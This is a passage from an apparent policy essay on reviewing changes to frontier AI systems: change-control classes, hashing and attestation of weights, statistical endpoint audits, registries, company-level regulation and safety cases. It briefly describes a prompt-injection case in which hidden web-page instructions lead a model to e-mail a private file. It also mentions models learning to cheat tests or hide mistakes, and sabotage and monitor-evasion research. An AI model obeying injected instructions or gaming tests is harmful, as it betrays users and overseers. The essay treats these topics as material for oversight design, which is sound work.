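Any change that fails a test also goes to review. The developer can immediately return to a reviewed configuration or switch off a tool and notify the reviewer within a day, because delaying emergency repairs would do harm.

The limit for free training is zero because small amounts of training can have large effects. The fine-tuning that taught Toolformer to use tools would have fallen within even the 0.1% limit for the notify class, so the developer would also have to repeat the tests of dangerous capabilities.

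#### A prompt edit

Suppose the developer wants shorter answers and adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to be brief and direct. The edit doesn't change the safety instructions, so it needs no new review if it passes the tests. The length of the edit doesn't matter in this plan, because a few added lines were enough to make Grok praise Hitler.

One of the tests uses harmful requests. Suppose the reviewed configuration gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of them, and the plan allows a rise of no more than 0.25 percentage points. If the edit really makes no difference, the number of requests that each version needs for an 80% chance of showing this is

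$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the rate of harmful answers and $\delta$ is the allowed rise. The value 1.645 reflects a 5% risk of passing an edit that reaches the limit. With $p = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.0025$, the formula gives about 9,800 requests. A developer can send that many short requests automatically, so a free change can still be a well-tested one.

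Suppose the developer sends 10,000 requests to each version, and the old one gives 50 harmful answers while the new one gives 55. The upper end of the confidence range for the rise is about 0.22 percentage points, so the edit passes. If the new version gave 60 harmful answers, the upper end would be about 0.27 points, and the edit would go to review. The log has to include every run, or a developer could repeat a failed test until it passed by luck. The tests need ordinary messages as well as harmful ones, because Grok's failures appeared in replies to unrelated posts.

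#### A new tool

Suppose the developer next gives the model a tool that sends e-mail from the user's account. If the user has to approve each message, the change belongs in the notify class. If the model can send messages without approval, the reviewer has to examine the change before the developer makes it. The plan classifies the tool by its permissions because the name "e-mail assistant" would fit both versions.

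The written evaluation also has to cover combinations with existing tools. If the model can already read web pages and the user's files, an attacker could hide instructions on a page telling the model to e-mail a private file to a stranger. Neither the browser nor the e-mail tool would create that risk alone. The user might notice the message and refuse to send it, but a tired user who approves fifty messages a day might not. A reviewer could therefore reasonably object to the notice and ask for a test with hostile web pages.

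New tools can also lengthen tasks, so the limit on reasoning covers the whole task, including repeated attempts and any agents the model starts. A limit on each attempt would have the same weakness as the limit on each activation of MCAS.

#### A large reinforcement learning run

Finally, suppose the developer trained the model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and now plans a reinforcement learning run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to improve its work on long programming tasks. That is 10% of the original compute, a hundred times the limit for the notify class, so the new weights need another review before release. The result would still count as the same model under the EU's same-model rule. The developer couldn't avoid the review by splitting the run into 200 updates of 0.05% each, because the third update would take the total above 0.1%.

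The plan controls the release of the new weights but not the training run. The reviewer could save time by starting with a checkpoint, but would have to repeat the behavioral tests on the final weights, since training on programming tasks could teach the model to cheat on tests or hide mistakes.

### Who does the sorting

In this plan, as at nuclear plants, the party that wants the change decides which class it belongs to. Carpenter and Ezell describe one reason companies might do this honestly. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants a good reputation with the regulator that will judge its next drug. A frontier developer is in a similar position because it releases a new model every few months. But Boeing also expected to bring more aircraft to the FAA, and its employees still looked for a description of MCAS that would attract less scrutiny.

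The reviewer could therefore inspect a random sample of the log. Suppose the developer records 200 free changes in a year and 10 of them belong in another class. A reviewer who examines 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. This is a fairly good way to catch a developer that habitually records too many changes as free, but it is a weak check if a single misclassified change could cause a disaster. The reviewer should also examine every change to permissions, since there will be fewer of those.

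### Unforeseeable effects

The main objection to such a plan is that nobody can foresee the effects of changing a general-purpose model. The manufacturer of the brain-scan software knows what the software is for, what a mistake looks like and how to count mistakes. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI involves "Knightian uncertainty", in which people can't list the possible harms or assign probabilities to them. CERRE points out that, under the AI Act, general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment with a defined purpose, so regulators have no assessed baseline to compare a modified version with.

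A full review would supply part of the missing baseline. It would record how often the reviewed configuration helped with dangerous requests and how well it performed in simulated attacks, and a frontier developer could compare later versions with those results. But the baseline would cover only what the reviewer tested. The plan above would have put the GPT-4o update in the notify class at best, and the update could have passed because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

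Another reply is that a plan can limit the change itself when nobody can predict its effects. For example, a reviewer can require a person to approve every e-mail a model sends, even without knowing how the model will use the e-mail tool. Such limits work well for tools, permissions and access, because software outside the model can enforce them. They work less well for prompts and hardly at all for training, where a limit on compute restricts the amount of training but doesn't control its result.

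The reactor rule's change procedure depends on engineers being able to trace a change's effects. An operator has to ask whether a change could cause a new type of accident, and an engineer can often answer from the drawings. Engineers can often identify the "areas affected" by a change to an aircraft in the same way, although even there the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants the FAA to publish a step-by-step method for finding them. A training update can alter every weight in a model, so a developer can't point to a part that the update left unchanged. When nobody can tell whether an update could cause a new type of accident, the cautious course is to assume that it could, which is why nearly all further training in the worked plan needs another review.

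The objection therefore rules out approving large training runs in advance, but not approving changes to prompts, tools and settings. Developers make these changes most often, and a month's review would be most wasteful for them. Without advance approval, a developer that ships 200 such changes a year would have to choose between a permanent backlog of reviews and no review.

The reviewer could also move the boundary between the classes as evidence accumulates. The developer could forecast the test results before running the tests and include the forecast in each notice. The reviewer would have some reason to raise the 0.1% limit if the forecasts for small training updates were accurate fifty times in a row, and should lower it if they were often wrong.

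## Checking that the model in use is the one reviewed

A change control plan doesn't protect anyone if customers get a version that isn't in the developer's log. The eCFR's *Inspection and tests* requires an aircraft manufacturer to show conformity before an FAA test. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, an airworthiness approval then certifies that the individual aircraft matches its approved design and is "in a condition for safe operation".

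Customers who use a model over a network see only the text that the provider's computers send back. Many machines hold copies of the weights, and the provider can replace any copy between requests. An inspector can examine the stored files, require a signed record from the hardware, or look in the answers for signs of a different model.

### Comparing stored weights

The reviewer records the hash of the weights it examined, and an inspector later compares it with the hash of the file in use. For published weights, anyone with a downloaded copy can do this. For a closed model, the inspector needs access to the developer's servers, because a matching file in an archive doesn't prove that the servers load it. Spot checks would help. If 50 of 1,000 servers ran different weights, checking 40 at random would give the inspector about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

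One reviewed model may need several hashes. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each with its own optimisations. If a developer converts the weights to another number format for one chip family, the reviewer would have to record the converted file's hash too, and ideally repeat the conversion to confirm that the file came from the reviewed weights.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the code of practice for general-purpose models, has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity. Its examples are a secure hash for a model distributed as a file and a web address for one offered as a service. The address is much weaker evidence, since the provider can serve a different model from the same address.

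Even if the weights on every server match the reviewed ones, the prompts or safeguards could differ, because the hash doesn't cover them. An inspector could also hash the prompt file, but other software might add instructions to the prompt the model receives, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

### Signed records from the hardware

Some chips can produce evidence of what they are running, in a process called attestation. They provide a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the computer's owner cannot secretly alter. In a typical design, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software hashes the weights. The chip signs both hashes with a private key installed by its manufacturer. An inspector verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those in the approval.

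Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much the protection slows a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to produce the first token. That slowdown seems acceptable, but a frontier model runs across tens of chips or more, so the result may not apply to it.

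Attestation can cover the system prompt and classifiers as well as the weights if the measured software also loads them, because their hashes can go into the same record. The record has to be tied to the connection that carries answers to the customer. Otherwise, it could describe one machine when another generated the answers.

The main obstacle is that the developer must cooperate by using suitable chips, issuing the records and letting someone examine the software behind the hashes. Cai and colleagues also point out that attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs could avoid relying on the manufacturer, but they are currently far too slow. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that one system needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

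### Comparing an endpoint's answers with reference weights

An inspector without access to the servers can still ask the model questions, but comparing its answers word for word with those from a reference copy doesn't help much, even with the randomness turned off. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions on two open-weight models, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their local copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Asking a model its name doesn't help much either, since a system prompt can give it another one.

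Gao and colleagues compare the overall pattern of answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the reference weights and to the endpoint, the address at which a service accepts requests. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two models, apart from scaling, is

$$d = \bar{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{API,API}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{ref,API}},$$

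where each $\bar{k}$ is an average count: between two reference answers, between two endpoint answers, and between one of each. Suppose pairs from the same source share 12 tokens on average, while pairs from different sources share only 9. The distance is then $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If both sources were the same model, it would be close to zero.

Even identical models would show some distance by chance, so the tester repeatedly splits the pooled answers at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If the original distance is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the tester concludes that the models differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

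In simulations, Gao and colleagues tested models using 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each. The test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test used Wikipedia text. A reviewer might therefore detect some retraining without having to guess its subject.

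In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI was one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Liang had co-founded the company, which the paper discloses, and it says he did the work in his Stanford role.

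A failed test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, or even that it is worse than the one reviewed. The distance between models was only moderately related to differences in their accuracy on a coding test. Storing the weights at lower precision can also trigger an alarm that a safety reviewer would dismiss after investigating.

Cai and colleagues later found the test less reliable. When they applied it to compressed versions of smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when the provider substituted the compressed version for only 20% of requests.

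### Newer audits

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A test that tolerates all these differences may fail to detect a substitute.

The method scores each answer by how surprising the claimed model would find it, as measured by

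$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that $s_t$ would have if the model had chosen the token itself. A typical answer has a $z$ near 0. The auditor first picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which removes most of the differences that honest configurations produce. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 such configurations.

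The researchers tested the method on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open-weight models, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. They also simulated providers that used a substitute for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao's test, adapted to tolerate the same honest configurations, never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared the two methods.

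The method performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform and tested with ordinary user settings. It never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This result matters most for safety review because an unreviewed update would often resemble the reviewed model just as closely. The main experiments also stop at 25% substitution, whereas an update usually replaces the model for everyone.

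*API-TAIL*'s honest configurations include a default system prompt, so the method deliberately tolerates some changes to prompts. That is reasonable for a customer who wants the advertised weights, but a safety reviewer who approved a whole configuration needs to detect a changed prompt.

Closed models are harder to check because outsiders can't run the weights. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to closed models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and audited three of the services in detail. To identify the models, they sent chosen questions and compared the answers with "fingerprints" of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the check and three more differed substantially from the official models.

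Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. Some endpoints scored less harmful than the official model and others nearly twice as harmful, so a safety study that used one could reach the wrong conclusion about the model it named. Zhang and colleagues caution that a matching fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that a service that passes once may later change.

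Unlike an ordinary customer, a reviewer of a closed model can keep a sealed copy of the approved configuration and use it as the reference. A reviewer with only a login can save answers during the review and compare later answers with them, since Gao's test works just as well when the reference is the same service at an earlier date. Either reference reflects the prompt and safeguards as well as the weights, but the reviewer has to update it after every approved change.

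The inspector should use ordinary customer accounts and vary the prompts, because a provider that recognised an audit could treat its queries differently. The inspector should also recheck any alarm, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every day, would produce three or four false alarms a year on an unchanged model.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers although Anthropic had not intended to change the models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this to infrastructure bugs alone. Outsiders can't fully check this account, but it is unusually detailed.

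The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

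A second bug, from 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third appeared after Anthropic tried to improve the code that chooses the next token by rewriting it and removing an old workaround that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that could make the software discard the most probable token.

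If Anthropic's explanation is right, the hashes of the stored weights would have matched throughout. A hardware record could have shown that the serving software had changed, but Anthropic had installed that software deliberately and thought it was sound. The aircraft rule's second condition, that the aircraft be fit to operate as well as built to its design, is useful here because the weights could conform to an approval while the service as a whole was faulty.

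In its early stage, the fault would have been hard to detect with output tests. At a fault rate of 0.8%, an audit of 200 independent requests would include fewer than two affected ones on average, and about a fifth of such audits would include none. At 16%, the average would be 32. Results from one sales channel would also have been weak evidence about another, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 described models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms". That may have been true of the weights, but the answers had differed between platforms.

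Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and user reports were confusing because each bug had different symptoms. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve customers. A change control plan should include both and treat serving software and routing as part of the reviewed configuration.

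### Version names that point to new weights

Customers choose a model by name, and the provider's software maps that name to a set of weights. Some names are meant to refer to different weights over time. In September 2025, Anthropic offered names ending in "-latest" that switched to a new snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and recommended dated names for finished products.

Similar model names can differ in whether they refer to a fixed model. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" refers to one fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration the company promises not to update. A reviewer who approved "claude-sonnet-4-5" by name would therefore also have approved any later snapshots of that version.

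Even a date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that customers get that version. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a user reports that Google silently redirected the 25 March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the 6 May version, except on its Vertex service. However, in a discussion started by arnaudsm, a commenter quotes an article on the new release as saying that the old version "now points to the most recent version". In another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer complains of worse answers, and someone confirms in a reply that the May version now redirects too. These are forum posts about preview models, which customers had less reason to expect to last.

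Suppose a regulator had approved only the March version, and a hospital's software requested it by name. After the redirect, the hospital would have been using unreviewed weights, even though its own code had not changed and its records still showed the approved name.

An approval should therefore name the hash and the configuration, and include the public name only for convenience. The service could return the exact version with every answer. When a provider retires a version, requests for it should fail with an error unless the customer has agreed to a replacement. An error is inconvenient, but the hospital would notice it.

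### What a registry would have to record

The national registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would require developers to confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Developers could group models into families and maintain details for only the most capable ones. This would give a government an overview of the industry at little cost, but would be too coarse for checking conformity. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was released and withdrawn within a week, so it could easily have fallen between two registry updates. The proposal's summary of what to record also doesn't include a hash of the weights.

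McKernon and colleagues want companies that use a frontier model to verify that it is registered. To do that reliably, a company needs to know which version it is getting. Anthropic already lets customers look up a model's identifier, display name and release time. A registry for checking conformity would need considerably more:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every public name, with the times at which it pointed to each version | Finding out which version answered a request on a given day |
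| Hashes of the weights in each number format | Checking stored files and hardware records |
| Versions of the serving software, with sampling and routing settings | Tracing faults that leave the weights unchanged |
| Versions of the system prompt, tools, classifiers and fallback models | Detecting changes to the rest of the configuration |
| The review that covers the version, or the rule that allowed the change without one | Establishing whether the approval still applies |
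| Saved answers to confidential test prompts | Comparing the live service with the reviewed one |

The developer's release software could add an entry automatically before each change takes effect, so nobody would have to fill out 200 forms for 200 prompt edits a year. If a provider tries two prompts at once, the registry should list both, and the provider should log which customers received which. The test prompts would have to stay confidential, and developers may want to keep their system prompts private too. Names, dates and hashes of the weights could be public, since nobody can reconstruct a model from a 64-character hash.

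## Reviewing the developer or its safety argument instead

A registry would have to record every prompt edit, server update and change of fallback model, and developers will keep finding new ways to alter their products. A reviewer could instead examine something that stays identifiable as the technology changes. One option is to place duties on the company that makes the models. Another is to review the safety case, which the developer would revise whenever the system changes.

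### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. They start with the difficulty of deciding which models a law covers. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies in general, but they think this one is getting worse. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

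Compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. If a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient architecture, then trains a successor with compute below the threshold, lawmakers have to decide how to treat the successor. They can settle these questions, but American states could settle them differently, and the same model could then be covered in one state but not another.

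A legislature could avoid proxies by naming the dangerous property itself, such as a persistent tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about what these properties are and how to measure them. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to look for the property, because finding it would trigger the rule's duties.

Even a law with a good threshold would need to define what counts as a new model. SB 1047's final version covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and cost more than $10 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any general definition will match the risk. Requiring disclosures after every tweak would be unworkable, and a looser rule could miss important changes.

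Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's security. Two models can also be dangerous together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks unpublished information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. A review of either model alone could miss the danger. Regulating how models are used wouldn't help much with risks such as deception, because the customer usually can't detect them.

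Companies, by contrast, are few and change slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten at the frontier in the United States. They compare these companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. The law can regulate a drug itself because nothing its maker does after the drug leaves the factory will usually make it riskier. The bank comparison fits a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Published weights are more like the drug because the developer can no longer alter the copies, although other people can.

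Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could count spending on computing instead. To stop a developer from dividing its spending among subsidiaries, regulators could borrow the tests for common control used in banking law.

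A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase a model's capabilities or create a substantial risk of severe harm, whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

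This argument is strong on whom a law should cover, but what a reviewer should examine is a separate question. A law could apply to every company that spends $1 billion and still require tests of each configuration. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties may concern the properties of models. Their disclosure rule also lets the developer judge which decisions are major. OpenAI probably would not have reported the GPT-4o update of April 2025 under that rule, because it didn't expect the update to cause serious harm. Whether a change matters is a better question than whether the model is new, but it is still hard to answer without tests.

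### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than other states in regulating developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as similar to the laws in California and New York, except that large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

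The law combines the two approaches to decide who is covered. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that qualifies must publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its security for unreleased weights. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and whether its internal controls work.

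The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the wording the governor signed may differ. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report describes and explains any material deviations and assesses whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

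Most of this is an audit of the developer against its own rules. If a framework sets a weak threshold for hacking ability and the company follows it, the auditor can report full compliance. The law also doesn't require the developer to wait for the audit before releasing a model. A company that skipped a required test in January might not hear about it from an auditor until the following year. According to Levi and colleagues, penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a $3 million penalty is 3% of the training cost.

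The audit could still improve the rules on updated models. Like California's law, the Illinois bill requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. An auditor with the release log could check whether the developer followed that explanation consistently, or whether it classed updates as minor whenever a new report would have been inconvenient. The bill also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A review tied to a product launch would miss a model that the company uses only internally.

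### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a similar approach. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each release. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. It covers every model then available to the public, and internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

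The first Risk Report, from February 2026, assesses several categories of risk from "Anthropic's AI systems". It lists all the Claude models and includes a section on the security of their weights. This format can account for risks that arise when several models work together, and nobody has to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 is a new model or a version of an older one.

However, if Anthropic changed a safeguard the day after a report's coverage date, readers might not learn of the change for about seven months, because Anthropic could publish that report a month later and the next one six months after that. The policy allows this, since Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to track and report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. Aviation law is much stricter, since a manufacturer needs approval before it makes a major change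 to a certified design.

The policy partly closes the gap by requiring Anthropic to publish an extra report when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic therefore still has to compare models, and it decides what "significantly" means.

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. Other reviewers may examine the reasoning in a Risk Report. Anthropic must arrange this if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request a review, and since April 2026 it has been able to approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic.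 The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision, so a critical review doesn't stop a release.

The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July, and METR published its reviews of two sections 97 and 113 days later, on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and METR had published a summary of its own tests of another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The reviews could still be right about Anthropic's methods, but customers were using models that the report didn't have to cover.

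GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about its constraints is better for a company than retaining commitments it won't follow. It also concludes that the new policy's value depends on how Anthropic implements it. An outsider needs access to more than the published reports to judge that implementation.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months and can observe how staff use models before release. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations in November were a partial step towards this.

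METR had already tried some of this work in the exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The findings apply to the period from 16 February to 16 March, not to a particular set of weights. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this, but a statement from the evaluator is more useful than redactions alone.

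Access of this kind can reveal faults that tests of a finished model would miss. METR reported in March that, in a separate exercise, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Those systems are not part of any model, and customers never see them.

Evaluators who depend on a company's consent can also lose their access. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A pledge to admit evaluators doesn't oblige a company to accept every evaluator, or to keep admitting one that has published unfavorable findings. An embedded team would be more independent if a regulator or the Illinois audit law guaranteed its access and the developer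 couldn't end the arrangement early.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The other candidate is the safety case, which OpenAI has already proposed for training runs. A safety case consists of a main claim about the system, the smaller claims it breaks down into, evidence for each of those, and an argument that together they establish the main claim.

A hypothetical chatbot, built much like Fable 5.1, has weights that can write working attacks on web browsers. Classifiers screen each request, and a weaker fallback model answers the ones they block. The developer claims that an ordinary customer can't get a working attack from the product.

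| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The classifiers catch nearly all requests for an attack | Results of automated and human attempts to get past them |
| The fallback model can't write a working attack | Tests of the fallback model without safeguards |
| Customers can't reach the main model without passing the classifiers | Server settings, and an inspector's attempts to find another route |

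The argument is that every request passes through the classifiers, that they divert the dangerous ones, and that the fallback model can't fulfil those. A reviewer can doubt the evidence for any of these claims, or accept all three and still reject the argument because it leaves something out. For example, it doesn't cover customers who combine the chatbot with a second model, as testers did with Fable 5.1.

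A chain of good evidence can also be weaker than it looks. If the reviewer has confidence $p_i$ in each supporting claim, then

$$P(\text{all the claims are true}) \geq 1 - \sum_i (1-p_i).$$

If a safety argument rests on three claims, each 95% likely to be true, the reviewer can be sure only that its conclusion is at least 85% likely to be true. With 20 claims at 99% each, the minimum is 80%. Both figures assume that the conclusion follows from the claims.

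Outsiders have reviewed the safety arguments in Anthropic's reports on sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

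METR has since rejected Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The finding is useful to a regulator that requires the developer to prove its case, because it means that a reader had too little reason to rely on the conclusion. It doesn't mean that the conclusion was false or that the models had changed.

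### Revising the case when the system changes

Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of frontier AI keep their safety cases continuously up to date. For the hypothetical chatbot, the developer could record which parts of the configuration each claim depends on. If it replaced the fallback model, the evidence for the second claim would no longer be valid, and the top-level claim would be unresolved until somebody tested the replacement.

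Some dependencies are easy to miss. If one of the chatbot's classifiers read the main model's activations, as Fable 5.1's probe does, retraining the main model could weaken the classifier even though nobody had edited it. The first claim would then depend on the main model's weights as well as the classifiers, and a developer that forgot to record this would keep relying on evidence from before the retraining.

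Measurements can also give the developer reason to reopen a claim. Suppose the case assumes that the classifiers miss no more than one attack in 1,000, and the developer tests them with 10,000 attacks every week. At that limit, about 10 attacks should get through each week. If 18 got through in one week, the developer should reopen the claim, because a miss rate at the limit would let 18 or more through in only about 1.4% of weeks. The developer can update a claim this way only if somebody has already written it down.

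A safety case can also define in advance which later models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope, much as a company can build one reactor design at any site within stated limits. The February 2026 argument similarly covered every Anthropic model less capable than Opus 4.6. A capability limit is sensible for the risk of automated research, which depends heavily on ability, but it would be a poor way to extend a claim about honesty, since a weaker model can easily be less honest than a stronger one.

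The document may change during the review. For Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and another received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected the public version to match the later one "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording". It published both reviews, listed the differences between them, and promised another review if the final text changed its opinion. METR (2026) did much the same for the February Risk Report. METR handled this carefully, but a regulator should ask for a fixed, numbered version before it starts.

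### Objections and replies

A well-run company can release a dangerous model. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it, so an auditor who checked only whether the company had a process and followed it might have found nothing wrong.

Reviewing the company should still reduce the number of bad releases. Suppose a developer makes 200 updates a year and four of them are dangerous. If its procedures catch 95% of those four, one will get through every five years on average. If they catch only half, two will get through every year. A company review can help distinguish these two cases, but a customer who wants to know whether this week's update is dangerous needs somebody to test it.

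The main worry with a safety case is that the developer writes it and can let it stop matching the system, as Boeing did with the safety assessment of MCAS. The developer also chooses which evidence to present, and a skilled writer can make a weak argument persuasive. Tying each claim to the hashes and settings of the configuration that supplied its evidence would make mismatches much easier to detect. Outside reviewers with access to unpublished material can address some of the selective use of evidence, and METR's verdict on the February report shows that they don't always agree with the company. They still can't assess a risk that neither they nor the developer has thought of.

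Open weights are the hardest case for both approaches. The developer may go bankrupt, lose interest or fall below the spending threshold while thousands of copies of its model remain in use. A safety case that relies on classifiers or on banning suspicious accounts no longer holds once somebody runs the weights without those safeguards. The Illinois bill requires a developer to keep each audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but it doesn't specify when a model that anyone can copy stops being deployed.

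Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related danger, in which models well behind the frontier become able to help many people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence, and they think regulation of the leading companies would remain necessary. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a particular set of weights is safe to publish, which still requires testing the weights without their safeguards.

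### Combining company duties with model tests

The scores below assume that the reviewer examines only the developer or only the safety case.

| Requirement | Developer | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Covers security, staff and unreleased models, but not necessarily what each model does | Can refer to every part of the system, but includes only the risks its authors thought of |
| Fixed during review | No, though a reviewer can choose a date or period | Yes, as a numbered version; the system it describes may keep changing |
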